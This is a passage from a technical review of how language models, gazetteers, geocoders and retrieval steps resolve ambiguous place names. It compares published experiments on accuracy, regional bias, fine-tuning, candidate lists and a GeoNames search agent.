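| Street | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.90 or 0.88 |

In the last cell, 0.88 is the F-score and 0.90 is the recall.

Examples helped GPT-4o most with ghettos, the label it had done worst on. They helped Llama 3 only with streets and made its results worse on three of the other four labels. A prompt that works for one model may not work for another. The examples also added information to the prompt, because they showed how people had labelled the same name elsewhere. A model could do better simply by copying the most frequent label.

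Adding a fact about the location to the prompt, such as the newspaper's home town, seems more useful for deciding which place is meant than for finding its exact position. In *Large Multi-modal Model Cartographic Map Comprehension for Textual Locality Georeferencing* (2025), naming the region cut GPT-4o's average error from 156 km to 40 km, apparently by preventing some very large errors. But the share of answers within 1 km fell from 4% to zero, and the share within 3 km fell from 16% to 12%. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that the test used only 25 descriptions, so each drop may be a single answer.

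More reasoning made little difference in the land-grant test. o3's average error was 25 km at the lowest reasoning setting and 24 km at the highest, which used about six times as much text. The prompt had already given the region, so the model had few distant places with the same name to rule out. But in the GDELT Project's Champaign example, where the state was in doubt, telling GPT-4 to reason about states changed one of its answers.

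### Uneven knowledge of the world

Models' geographical knowledge also varies by region, but studies measure it in different ways. In *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025) gave models the names of about 4,900 cities with more than 100,000 people and asked for each city's country. In *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, Stillman and Kruspe (2025) instead gave models the coordinates of 20 random points on land in each of 177 countries and asked which country each point was in.

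Both studies included a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, although Stillman and Kruspe used version 3.1. The table shows how often each version named the right country.

| Continent | From a city's name | From random coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 71% | 17% |
| Asia | 81% | 39% |
| Europe | 71% | 66% |
| North America | 78% | 50% |
| South America | 77% | 47% |
| Oceania | 93% | 48% |

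The model was about four times as accurate in Europe as in Africa when given coordinates, but equally accurate on both continents when given city names. Random points often fall in remote areas, and the studies averaged their results differently, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model that can't identify which African country contains a point may correctly name the country that contains Ouagadougou. The coordinate test measures general knowledge of the map and has little bearing on ambiguous names.

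Stillman and Kruspe also found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama got 18% of countries correct, compared with 40% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model often answered China or Italy, and it named more populous countries more often. This resembles prominence bias, except that the model was falling back on a well-known country when it didn't know the answer, rather than choosing between places with the same name.

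The city test does include shared names, so its results are harder to interpret as a measure of knowledge. Decoupes and colleagues attribute the low scores for North America to cities named after European ones, which the models tended to place in Europe. But the test counts "Greece" as an error for Athens in the US state of Georgia, even though nothing in the question indicates the American city. The researchers expect better results when other place names appear with the city.

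They also describe Africa as the continent that models understand least. That holds for several of their models, but GPT-3.5 was right for 81% of African cities, compared with 75% of North American cities and 71% of European ones. Shared names may have lowered the North American score enough to hide a difference in knowledge. Testing only cities with unique names would remove that effect.

Other evidence of regional gaps is stronger, but it also concerns general knowledge. In GPSBench, models named the right city from coordinates for 14.7% of points in North America, 11.0% in Western Europe, 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) found that models were worse at reconstructing travel routes in Africa, South America and the Middle East than in Europe and North America.

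Another measurement by Decoupes and colleagues may matter more for ambiguous names. They compared the lists of numbers that models use to represent city names, and found that the numbers for African cities were often closer to those for Western cities than to those for their own neighbours. As with Sydney and its suburb, a nearby town may therefore be only a weak clue, so a shared name in an African news report could be harder to resolve than one in a European report. No one appears to have tested this with matched articles from the two continents.

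## Looking up the model's answer in a gazetteer

Models name a place's state and county more reliably than its coordinates, so a system can have the model write out the full place name, such as "Hurricane, Putnam County, West Virginia, United States", and then look up the coordinates with a geocoder. The matching gazetteer entry may also give the place's population or boundary.

Hu and colleagues' fine-tuned models work this way. The paper appeared online in September 2024 and in print in 2026, but all its models date from 2023, so its results are better evidence about the method than about what current models could do with it.

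### Training a model to write full references

The researchers trained their models on LGL because its local newspaper articles contain many ambiguous place names. LGL gives a GeoNames number for each name. The researchers used this number to look up the county, state and country and write out the correct reference. Most of the articles are long and American, so they added 145 short examples about places around the world, which ChatGPT wrote and a person checked. This gave them 4,291 examples in total.

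Each example contains an instruction, a text and the correct reference. The text has markers on either side of the place name to be resolved, and the instruction repeats that name. Results were much worse when the instruction left out the name and referred only to the markers.

A model trained to write coordinates directly often got them wrong, or gave different ones each time it was given the same name.

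The main tests used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Baichuan2 and Falcon, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The researchers used LoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of additional parameters instead of changing the existing ones. The 7-billion-parameter models needed about 14 GB of graphics memory.

To place a new name, the fine-tuned model first writes a reference. A program then searches for that reference in GeoNames, Nominatim and ArcGIS, in that order, until one returns a match. Hu and colleagues left out Google's geocoder because of its cost.

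### An accuracy of 0.91, and the names behind it

On the seven collections with 83,365 names, the fine-tuned Mistral scored 0.91 for accuracy within 161 km, compared with 0.84 for the voting system that Hu and colleagues built in 2022. The voting system groups nearby answers from its seven members, giving extra votes to the more accurate members, and returns the centre of the largest group.

Two of the collections, writing about the English Lake District (34,713 names) and WikToR (25,242), make up 72% of the test. Mistral beat the voting system by nine points on the first and seven on the second. It led by six or seven points on the two sets of modern news, but by only one on 19th-century newspapers, and the two methods tied on the American Civil War documents. If every collection counted equally, Mistral would score about 0.90 and the voting system about 0.85.

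A much larger model added little. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 but took nearly 45 hours on four graphics processors. The 7-billion-parameter models took 6 to 11 hours on one, and the voting system took 61 hours in total. The language models' times exclude the geocoder searches, which could add considerably to them.

Most systems in the comparison also did better on towns, states and countries than on roads, rivers and individual buildings. The fine-tuned models placed roads and buildings more accurately than the older systems, but the voting system did better than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on natural features such as rivers and hills. The test included only 314 roads and bridges and 482 sites such as hospitals and churches, although local news often gives locations of this kind.

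### How much the fine-tuning adds

Hu and colleagues also tested chat versions of three of the models without fine-tuning them, using the same geocoders and giving each model three examples in the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy with three examples | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.90 |

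Two of the three models beat the voting system's 0.84 without fine-tuning, so much of the improvement over older methods must come from having the model write a reference and then looking it up in a gazetteer. The researchers nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning is necessary.

The reported errors also suggest that the models had trouble following the instructions. The smaller Llama 2 sometimes repeated the prompt, and Mistral answered "Edmonton, Ky, United States" when asked about "Ky". The larger Llama 2 wrote "Paris, United States", which leaves the geocoder to choose among several towns. Newer models follow instructions much better, so they would probably gain less from fine-tuning, although this experiment can't show how much less.

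### Comparing the geocoders

The choice of geocoder mattered more than the choice of model. Hu and colleagues tried eight ways of looking up the references that the fine-tuned Mistral had written. One used Photon, which searches OpenStreetMap, as Nominatim does, but accepts inexact matches.

| Geocoders, in the order used | Accuracy within 161 km | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Nominatim | 0.60 | 7,234 km |
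| GeoNames | 0.65 | 6,323 km |
| GeoNames, Nominatim | 0.86 | 1,601 km |
| Photon | 0.88 | 294 km |
| ArcGIS | 0.89 | 273 km |
| GeoNames, Photon | 0.89 | 282 km |
| GeoNames, ArcGIS | 0.90 | 269 km |
| GeoNames, Nominatim, ArcGIS | 0.91 | 211 km |

Nominatim and Photon use the same map data, so most of the 28-point gap between their scores must come from how they match names.

The stricter geocoders' mean errors suggest that they often found nothing. GeoNames placed 65% of names within 161 km, but its mean error was 6,323 km, so the other 35% must have been wrong by about 18,000 km on average, almost the greatest possible distance on Earth. Searches with no result were probably counted as errors of 20,039 km, the penalty the paper gives entity linkers when they return no coordinates.

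If so, we can estimate how many of the failures were blanks and how many were wrong places. The figures below assume that misplaced names were wrong by about 2,300 km on average, as they were when all three geocoders were used. The estimates could be off by a point or two.

| Geocoders | Within 161 km | Wrong place | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoNames | 65 in 100 | about 4 | about 31 |
| GeoNames, Nominatim | 86 in 100 | about 7 | about 7 |
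| GeoNames, Nominatim, ArcGIS | 91 in 100 | about 9 | almost none |

Each additional geocoder turned most of the remaining blanks into correct points and some into wrong ones. About one in eight of the points Nominatim added was wrong, compared with roughly two in seven of those ArcGIS added. Accuracy within 161 km counts a blank and a wrong point as equally bad, so the full sequence scores best on that measure. Reviewers may prefer a blank to a wrong point, because they can see that something is missing. A system should at least record which geocoder supplied each point, so that reviewers can check the ArcGIS results first.

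### Exact and fuzzy matching

Hu and colleagues describe GeoNames and Nominatim as needing an exact match. Such a search can fail even when the reference is correct. Nominatim found nothing for "Bantam, Litchfield County, Connecticut, United States", but found the town when the researchers removed the county.

ArcGIS and Photon use fuzzy matching, which accepts an entry that resembles the reference. This helps when the model gets one part of the reference wrong. GeoNames and Nominatim rejected a reference that put Dean Woods Road in the wrong Kentucky county, but ArcGIS returned a point near the road.

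Fuzzy matching can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Given "Zhejiang, China", ArcGIS returned a village called Zhejiang in the Guangxi region, more than 1,000 km from Zhejiang province. GeoNames and Nominatim both found the province, so the system tries them first and ArcGIS last.

A compromise is to search for the whole reference and then remove one containing unit at a time, starting with the county. This would find Bantam without allowing every kind of near match. Removing the county is riskier when a state has several places with the same name. Wijegunarathna and colleagues note that Wisconsin has at least four inhabited places called Springfield, and without the county a geocoder can't determine which one the answer refers to.

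The program can also compare the entry it gets back with the reference it sent. A different state or country is a clear warning, but this comparison would miss the Zhejiang error, because the village has the right name and is in China. To catch it, the program would also need to know that the model meant a province. Gazetteers record place types, but not consistently. "Park" in the official United States gazetteer can include cemeteries and museums, which have separate types in GeoNames. A check should therefore use broad types, such as town, province or river.

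### Invented places and real places in the wrong country

A look-up can expose a reference to a place that doesn't exist. Mistral, for example, put Kirikiri Prison in Auckland instead of Lagos, and Bellamy in Jefferson County, West Virginia, instead of Alabama. An exact search for either answer should find nothing, which indicates that something is wrong but doesn't give the correct location.

If the program then tries a fuzzy geocoder, it may lose that warning. A search for the prison could return the city of Auckland, and a search for Bellamy could return the middle of Jefferson County. The geocoder could also ignore the county and find the right Bellamy by luck. The program can guard against the Auckland and Jefferson County errors by rejecting any entry whose name doesn't include "Kirikiri" or "Bellamy".

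A gazetteer look-up can't detect that the model has chosen the wrong place if that place exists. If the model writes "Paris, France" for an event in Paris, Texas, a geocoder will find the French capital, and the name, type and containing units will all match. The same happens if the model writes "Hurricane, Washington County, Utah" when the article is about Hurricane, West Virginia.

A gazetteer lookup rarely catches errors from prominence bias, because a well-known place is almost certain to be in the gazetteer. By the estimate above, about 4 names in 100 led to a GeoNames entry more than 161 km from the correct point. Some of these were probably large areas with two reasonable centres, but the rest were real places that the writer didn't mean. Avoiding these errors requires checking the article again or giving the model a list of candidates to compare before it answers, as in the researchers'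 2025 system.

### Uneven coverage

Identifying the right place is of little use if the gazetteer doesn't list it. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Mapping the GeoNames Gazetteer*, a quarter of all the names in GeoNames in May 2013 were in the United States. Nepal had more names than India and the United Kingdom combined, apparently because of a project the European Union funded in 2001. Iran had almost as many as Germany.

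Much of the data for places outside the United States and Canada came from American government bodies, including a military mapping agency. This may explain the detailed coverage of Iran, North Korea and Sri Lanka. Volunteers added many places in Haiti after its 2010 earthquake. The counts are 13 years old, but they show that a single project or disaster can determine what a gazetteer contains.

Graham and De Sabbata (2015), in *Mapping information wealth and poverty*, linked uneven gazetteer coverage to countries' policies on internet access and open data, as well as their wealth and population. Acheson, De Sabbata and Purves (2017), in *A quantitative analysis of global gazetteers*, found that coverage of some types of feature changes sharply at national borders. A system might therefore find a stream on one side of a border but miss a similar one on the other.

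GeoNames has gaps even in well-mapped countries. De Sabbata and Acheson (2016) found it far less detailed for Great Britain than the gazetteers of Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency. For events in a single country, a national gazetteer may be the better choice.

An entry can also exist but lack useful details. In the 2013 data, most GeoNames entries in Africa and Asia had a recorded population of zero. A geocoder that used population to choose between places with the same name would rank such a town below any namesake with a recorded population above zero.

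Hu and colleagues' tests don't measure how well their system would place a village in an African news report, where the model may have less information and the gazetteer may have no entry. They believe the system has no geographic bias because its accuracy was at least 0.88 on every collection except the Civil War documents, but 47% of the test names come from the Lake District collection or from newspapers published in England. WikToR covers the world more evenly, but its articles usually state the larger units that contain each place.

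### Local and historical names

People often use names that official sources omit, such as "Brum" for Birmingham in England, or "the South of France", which has no exact boundary. Wijegunarathna and colleagues describe a study that found about 20 place names in and around Cardiff that appeared on a classified-advertising website but not in an Ordnance Survey gazetteer. Horde-Vo and colleagues attribute such gaps to the administrative focus of most gazetteers, which also leave out historical names and names in other languages.

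Older texts also contain unfamiliar spellings. In *Basreh or Basra?*, Zhou, Cole and Chen (2024) studied the diaries of Joseph Svoboda, who worked on a steamship on the Tigris in the late 19th century and spelled Arabic names in his own way. In one diary, the researchers knew the true positions of 132 places. GeoNames or Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, had an entry within 10 km of 88 of them. The system retrieved such an entry for only 50 and placed 39 within 10 km. Most of the failures therefore happened before the system had to choose among candidates.

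The system looked up place names in the gazetteer well partly because it generated other spellings. Translating names into Arabic and back turned "Basreh" into "Basra", and a set of spelling rules turned "Gorna" into "Gurna". These two methods accounted for 11 of the correct answers. Looser searches also returned irrelevant places, such as Shanghai for "Hai".

Used alone, Nominatim returned points for 58 of the places. Only 27 of those points were within 161 km of the correct location, so more than half were seriously wrong. When a text has unusual spellings, a result from a geocoder is weak evidence that it found the right place.

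### Names that no gazetteer lists

When a name isn't in any gazetteer, other information in the text may still locate it. In *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records*, Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2026) worked with 13,746 notes on where people had collected plants in New Zealand. They found 520 names that didn't match any entry in the national gazetteer, GeoNames or OpenStreetMap. They checked 50 of these by hand and found that 30 were real places missing from the gazetteers. The others were mostly misspellings, abbreviations or general words such as "airport".

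That suggests about 310 unlisted places, including farms, schools, survey points and a tearoom. Because this estimate comes from a sample of 50, the true number could easily be 70 higher or lower. The researchers expect more such names in countries with poorer maps.

They located these places by reversing the directions in the notes. If someone collected a plant one mile south-east of Maumaupaki Trig, a survey point, then the survey point is one mile north-west of the plant. The plant's coordinates are known, and several notes that mention the same place narrow down where that place is.

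The researchers compared three ways of combining the notes, using 365 places whose positions they knew but withheld. The first method drew an area on the map for each note and kept only the part where they all overlapped. The second scored possible points by how well they fitted all the notes together. The third gave the notes and coordinates to GPT-5.1 and asked for an answer and its reasoning. The researchers replaced the place's name with an invented one so that the model couldn't rely on memory.

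| Method | Typical (median) error | Mean error | Within 1 km | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping areas | 1.72 km | 9.19 km | 20% | 108 places |
| Scoring of points | 1.43 km | 8.95 km | 36% | none |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.80 km | 5.89 km | 28% | none |

The overlap method often failed because one inaccurate note could leave no area common to all the notes. GPT-5.1 could give less weight to a note that didn't fit the others, which helps explain its low mean error. When the notes gave only directions, GPT-5.1's typical error was 1.41 km, compared with 5.25 km for the scoring method.

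This approach would be harder to use on news. Every place in the test appeared in at least three notes with known coordinates, while a news report may mention an unlisted farm only once. Fernando and colleagues describe an earlier method that instead estimates an unlisted place's location from places whose names begin or end similarly, or that appear with it in news articles. Its average error was often more than 100 km, so its estimates might be precise enough to identify the region but not to send help.

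Some locations have no name, only a description such as "about midway between Winsford and Crewe". A geocoder can find the two towns, and a model can then work out the point between them. Masis and O'Connor tested this with a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Its average error was 89 km with the description alone and 28 km when it was also given the correct coordinates of the places mentioned.

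When the coordinates came from Google's geocoder instead, the average error rose to 152 km, worse than with no look-up. But the model's rectangles around the locations overlapped the correct ones more than without the geocoder, so the higher average may come from a few look-ups that found a distant place with the same name. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters improved on both measures with Google's geocoder, and its average error fell from 1,944 to 241 km. With correct coordinates, its average error was 136 km, so look-up errors made this model less accurate too.

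## Giving the model candidates or a search tool before it answers

A system can look up a place name in a gazetteer before the model answers, a step researchers call retrieval. For an event in Paris, Texas, the candidates given to the model would then include the Texan city, whereas a look-up after the model has answered can't catch a wrong choice between two real places. Grounding is the broader aim of tying an answer to an entry in an outside source rather than relying on the model's memory.

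Systems with retrieval usually score higher than systems without it, but most comparisons change several things at once. A clean test would run the same model twice on the same marked names, with the same instructions and final look-up, and provide the retrieved information in only one run. Researchers have tried three main designs: a list of candidates in the prompt, a search tool that the model operates, and a search that follows the gazetteer's hierarchy. The main results for all three come from less controlled comparisons.

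### A list of candidates in the prompt

Hu and colleagues' 2025 system searches GeoNames for every marked name before the model answers. It ranks entries whose main or alternative name matches exactly above partial matches, and sorts each group by population. The first 17 entries go into the prompt as full references. For "Hurricane", the town in Utah comes first, the one in West Virginia second, and Lac Hurricane in Quebec, a partial match, seventeenth.

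The instructions warn the model that the right place may not be on the list and tell it to use its own knowledge as well. The model then writes a full reference for each name. The program looks up each reference in GeoNames, or in Nominatim if GeoNames has no match.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on LGL, with candidate lists in the training examples. Its accuracy within 161 km on the seven test collections was 0.93, up from 0.90 for the same model in the older design. That means about 7 errors per 100 names instead of 10, or 30% fewer, though both scores are rounded and the true reduction could be from about 21% to 38%.

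Besides adding the candidate lists, the new system resolves all the marked names in a text together, while the older one resolved them one at a time. The two changes may reinforce each other. Given the lists for two names, the model can use the fact that Putnam County, West Virginia, is a candidate for one and contains a candidate for the other. Hu and colleagues report results with neither change and with both. Separating the effects would also require a run with only the lists and a run with only joint resolution.

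Part of the gain may also come from the final look-up. In the 2024 system, GeoNames apparently had no match for about three in ten of the model's references. In the new system, GeoNames resolves most references, and only a small fraction go to Nominatim. The model's answers are probably easier to match because the candidates show it how GeoNames words its entries. Easier matching makes the map more accurate, but it isn't evidence that the model chooses better between places with the same name.

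The system's running time fell from 10.8 hours to 1.4 despite the longer prompts, because it handles several names at once and uses faster software to run the model.

### How the right place drops off the list

*Geo-Semantic-Parsing* (Nizzoli, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2020) reports that a GeoNames search for "Rome" returned 5,331 records. That is too many to sensibly include in a prompt, so a program has to choose which ones the model sees. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking, which uses only name and population, can leave out the right place.

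The overall accuracy of such a system depends on three rates:

accuracy = *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *m*

Here *r* is the share of names for which the list includes the right place, *c* is how often the model chooses that place when it is there, and *m* is how often the model gets the name right when it isn't. Suppose *c* is 0.96 and *m* is 0.5. If the list includes the right place for 95% of names, accuracy is about 0.94. At 80%, accuracy falls to about 0.87, even though *c* is unchanged. Hu and colleagues don't report *r*, which would show whether the remaining errors come from the list or the model.

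Ranking candidates by population works worst for small places with common names. Even an exact match is left off the list if 17 places with the same name have larger recorded populations, and entries with no recorded population are the most likely to be left off. The ranking also puts the best-known places at the top, which may encourage prominence bias. Hu and colleagues plan to rank candidates partly by their location relative to other places mentioned in the text, which should bring more small local places onto the list.

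Lin, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *RACCOON*, tested several ways of building the list. Their system first asks GPT-4o-mini which country each name is in. It then searches GeoNames with that country as a guide, sorts the matches by population, and gives the model the first 20, with their coordinates, states and place types. The researchers removed or changed one part at a time:

- With one candidate instead of 20, accuracy within 161 km fell by about five points on each of three collections, GeoVirus, GeoWebNews and LGL.
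- Without the country step, the mean error on LGL rose from 284 to 525 km, and the share of names in the right country fell from 98% to 95%.
- Without sorting by population, a version that used Gemini instead of GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on GeoVirus, where accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.84. On LGL its area score improved from 0.16 to 0.13.

The first result is fairly clear evidence that alternatives help, because the rest of the system stayed the same. The last result suggests that population is a reasonable guide for GeoVirus, which features countries and major cities, but a poor one for local news. Lin and colleagues also found that more populous matches could push a small place with a common word in its name, such as "North", off the list.

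### The same model without a list

Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini without GeoNames, but comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The version without GeoNames had to find the place names as well as locate them, and the researchers scored only the names that exactly matched the annotators'. The version with candidates received the annotated names, so its score covers many more of them.

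Some names went unscored when the model worked alone. The last column of the table shows what share of them the model would have had to place correctly to match the full system's number of correct answers.

| Collection | Model alone, within 161 km | With 20 candidates, within 161 km | Needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoVirus | 79% of 1,668 names | 86% of 2,166 names | more than 100% |
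| GeoWebNews | 87% of 892 names | 90% of 1,439 names | 94% |
| LGL | 90% of 2,964 names | 85% of 4,439 names | 73% |

On GeoVirus, the full system would have beaten the model alone even if the model had placed every unscored name correctly. The same is almost certainly true on GeoWebNews. On LGL, either could be more accurate, because a model that was right for 90% of the names it found might well be right for 73% of the others. This makes the comparison least certain on the collection where retrieval would be most useful, since LGL has the most local and ambiguous names.

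Even the full system's clear win on GeoVirus may have little to do with choosing among namesakes. The model alone put 97% of its names in the right country, compared with 96% for the full system. It probably did worse overall because it had to recall the coordinates, while the full system could copy them from GeoNames. A fairer version without retrieval would write a full reference for each place and look up the coordinates afterwards. Any remaining difference would then be more likely to come from the choice of place.

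Retrieval also seems to change the kind of mistake a model makes. Lin and colleagues found that when the right place was missing from the candidate list, the model could give a completely wrong answer, whereas without a list it usually chose roughly the right area. On GeoWebNews, the mean error was 208 km with candidates and 108 km without, although the two averages are for different sets of names. For a national map, a model without a candidate list could therefore be safer where the gazetteer has poor coverage.

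### An agent that searches GeoNames

A model can also do the searching itself. Cafferata and colleagues built an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next one. For each marked passage, the agent can take three kinds of action:

1. It searches GeoNames for a piece of text, with a country code if the context suggests one.
2. It selects an entry, adds a short explanation, and notes whether the mention is literal.
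3. It finishes and gives its reason for stopping.

Unlike a model given a fixed list of candidates, a model with a search tool can search again if the first results look wrong, for example by removing accents or using another spelling found in the document. But its queries also limit which places the search returns. If it adds the French country code to a search for "Paris", the results won't include the city in Texas. Saving a record of the searches would at least let someone find this mistake.

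Some failures may come from the instructions, which allow 15 actions per passage and at most two searches per place. The researchers had already merged neighbouring names, so one passage can contain a list of towns. Eight towns would need at least eight searches, eight selections and a final action, which is 17 actions in total. If every town needed a second search, the agent would use its last action on the fifth town.

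Other instructions also affect which entry the agent selects. It is told to prefer towns to vague regions when the context points to them, and to maximise accuracy within 100 miles. For "Dar-fur", it chose North Darfur instead of the larger region of Darfur, and the preference for precise answers may have contributed. A user who needs the right administrative unit may want to change the stated goal.

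Cafferata and colleagues compared the agent with an older rule-based geocoder on 47 humanitarian documents containing 969 marked names. Precision is the share of a system's selections that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct places it found.

| What had to be right | Agent, precision | Rules, precision | Agent, recall | Rules, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact GeoNames entry | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
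| A point within 161 km | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| The country | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The agent's lead in precision is 19 points for exact entries but 8 points for answers within 161 km. More than half of the improvement therefore came from choosing the right entry among nearby or overlapping ones, such as a city and the province around it, and at most 8 points came from avoiding distant namesakes. The instructions about when to choose a country, a province or a town may explain much of the larger lead on exact entries.

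The agent's recall is lower than its precision because it left some places without an answer. The two figures imply that it made about 90 selections for every 100 places in the answer key, and 79 of those were correct. At least 10 places in 100 therefore got no selection. The answer key consists of GeoNames entries, so the gazetteer contained these places, and the agent either failed to find them or stopped too early.

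This experiment shows that a model with a search tool chooses GeoNames entries better than a rule-based system does. It doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the rule-based system also matches names to GeoNames. Cafferata and colleagues didn't run the same model without the tool, and it might have done nearly as well by writing full references from memory. The paper also doesn't name the model that ran the agent, which makes it harder to do that missing run now and to compare the scores with those of newer systems.

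The answer key is also probably biased towards the system whose mistakes look more reasonable. Two annotators made it by reviewing the outputs of both systems and then resolving their disagreements, and an annotator who starts from a plausible answer may accept it more readily than one who searches from scratch.

### Who benefits from the agent

Cafferata and colleagues also compared error rates by region and national income. An error here means that the system didn't put a place within 161 km of the correct point.

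| Group | Agent | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 25% | 34% |
| Asia | 24% | 43% |
| Americas | 6% | 44% |
| Europe | 0% | 58% |
| Low-income countries | 25% | 30% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 21% | 44% |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 23% | 42% |
| High-income countries | 7% | 65% |

The gap between the best and worst income groups roughly halved, from 35 to 18 points. The gap between continents stayed about the same, at 24 points for the rules and 25 for the agent.

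The rule-based system made the most errors in high-income countries and the fewest in low-income ones, while the agent did the opposite. The agent's error rate was 58 percentage points lower than the rule-based system's in high-income countries, but only 5 points lower in low-income countries. The researchers describe the agent as more equitable, and its error rates do differ less between income groups. But it puts people in poorer countries at a disadvantage, and humanitarian agencies do much of their work there.

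The European figure is based on very few names. Less than 2% of the literal names in the full collection were in Europe, so a typical sample of 969 would include fewer than 20. A model could get all of them right and still have a true error rate of 10% or more.

The agent's higher error rates in Africa and Asia could come from gaps in the model's knowledge, sparse GeoNames entries or unusual spellings in the reports. Running the model without the tool would help separate these causes. If it had trouble with the same places without the tool, a better gazetteer alone would probably not fix the errors.

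### Searching from continents down to counties

Horde-Vo and colleagues tested a design in which the search itself selects the place. Their gazetteer has 51,249 entries, each with a short description drawn from the gazetteer's own data or Wikipedia. The simple version uses a text encoder to compare every description with the place name and about 50 words of context, then returns the place whose description is most similar.

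The other version is a beam search, which keeps several options open at each level of the hierarchy instead of committing to one:

1. It compares the text with the seven continents and keeps the best three.
2. It compares the text with the countries in those continents and keeps the best 20.
3. It does the same with the states and provinces in those countries and keeps 50.
4. It does the same with the county-level units in those provinces and keeps 100.
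5. It returns the best match among everything it has kept, at any level.

In the last step, the system can answer with a country if no county fits well. The table shows some results for two encoders, BGE and EmbeddingGemma ("Gemma"), using descriptions from the gazetteer.

| Encoder and collection | Right country, simple | Right country, beam | Within 161 km, simple | Within 161 km, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
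| BGE, GeoVirus | 26% | 84% | 12% | 47% |
| BGE, LGL | 27% | 71% | 22% | 35% |
| BGE, WikToR | 47% | 64% | 43% | 34% |
| Gemma, GeoVirus | 70% | 90% | 53% | 56% |
| Gemma, LGL | 52% | 56% | 47% | 36% |
| Gemma, WikToR | 49% | 68% | 46% | 43% |

Five encoders, two kinds of description and four collections give 40 such comparisons. The beam search put more names in the right country in 38 of them. Accuracy within 161 km rose in 20 and fell in 19. It rose in nine of the ten comparisons on GeoVirus and eight of the ten on TR-News, but in only three on LGL, which contains local news, and none on WikToR, whose articles were chosen for their ambiguous names.

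Horde-Vo and colleagues suggest that the encoders represent states and provinces poorly. An article about Putnam County that never mentions West Virginia may not look much like a description of West Virginia. If the state isn't among the 50 that the search keeps, later steps can't recover the county. The simple search avoids this problem because it can match the county's name directly.

Finding the right country also helps less in LGL, where most of the names are American. Of the 3,200 American entries in this gazetteer, 56% share their name with another American entry, so a system that knows the event was in the United States may still have to choose between places with the same name.

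The simple search had a shortcut that the beam search lacked. If a place with exactly the right name appeared among its best matches, it returned that place even when another description was more similar. Adding a similar shortcut to the beam search hardly changed the encoders' results. Gemma's accuracy on LGL went from 36% to 34%, so the missing shortcut probably doesn't explain the drop.

Both versions search the same gazetteer entries, so the experiment measures only the effect of the hierarchy. Together with RACCOON's results, it suggests that narrowing the search by country is usually worthwhile, but discarding whole states early is risky. A program could instead rank candidates in likely states higher and keep the others on the list.

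### When correct information makes the answer worse

Masis and O'Connor came closest to a clean test. They gave each model descriptions such as "about midway between Winsford and Crewe", once alone and once with the correct coordinates of the places mentioned. The table gives the average errors for models without fine-tuning.

| Model | Description alone | With correct coordinates |
|---|---|---|
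| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 4,428 km | 7,659 km |
| Llama, 70 billion | 120 km | 83 km |
| Llama, 405 billion | 69 km | 92 km |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 1,156 km | 152 km |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 115 km | 36 km |

Three of the five models improved when given the coordinates of the places mentioned. The smallest Llama was useless with or without them. The largest was the best of the five without the coordinates but got worse with them, as the share of its predicted rectangle that overlapped the correct one fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Masis and O'Connor found that models often used the highest and lowest coordinates they received as the edges of their answer. This made the rectangle too big, because the places mentioned often lie around the target.

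A model that can already roughly locate a place without help can therefore become less accurate if it relies too heavily on the information it is given. Candidate lists could have the same effect, especially when they omit the right place. Retrieval may help stronger models less and harm them more, although the evidence for that is thin because it comes from one Llama model.

Another of their runs shows how much of an apparent benefit can come from the procedure rather than the outside source. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave it coordinates from different places:

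| Coordinates supplied | Average error | Overlap score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,944 km | 0.06 |
| written from memory by a 70-billion-parameter Llama | 628 km | 0.17 |
| found by Google's geocoder | 241 km | 0.27 |

About three-quarters of the improvement in average error, and about half of the improvement in overlap score, appeared before the system consulted any outside source. Splitting the task into two steps and using a larger model's memory evidently helped a great deal. Without the middle row, readers could easily credit the geocoder with the whole improvement.

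The comparison is still imperfect, partly because the researchers fine-tuned separate versions of Qwen to work with and without coordinates. Models without coordinates also tended to answer at once, while those with coordinates often reasoned first. Above all, the task doesn't test ambiguous names, because in the runs with correct coordinates, someone had already decided which Winsford and which Crewe the description meant.

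Ren, Bai and Pereira Roders made the reverse comparison in *Extracting and Aggregating Hierarchical Toponyms in Abstracts of Scientific Articles*, keeping GeoNames and adding a model. The task was to list the most specific places in each of 500 abstracts from urban studies. Matching names to GeoNames by rules took 26 minutes. When the fine-tuned Llama 2 from Hu and colleagues' 2024 system wrote full references before the matching, precision and recall rose to 0.95, but the run took over nine hours. In one abstract, the rules alone had linked "western Washington" to counties called Washington in Idaho and Oregon, while the model recognised the state.

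GPT-4.1 working alone did worse than either version, which Ren and colleagues attribute to gaps in its geographical knowledge. But GPT-4.1 is a different model from Llama 2, was given different instructions, and had to combine the places into a list by itself. The experiment is good evidence that a model improves on simple gazetteer matching, but these differences make it much weaker evidence that a gazetteer helps a model.

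### Removing only the retrieval step

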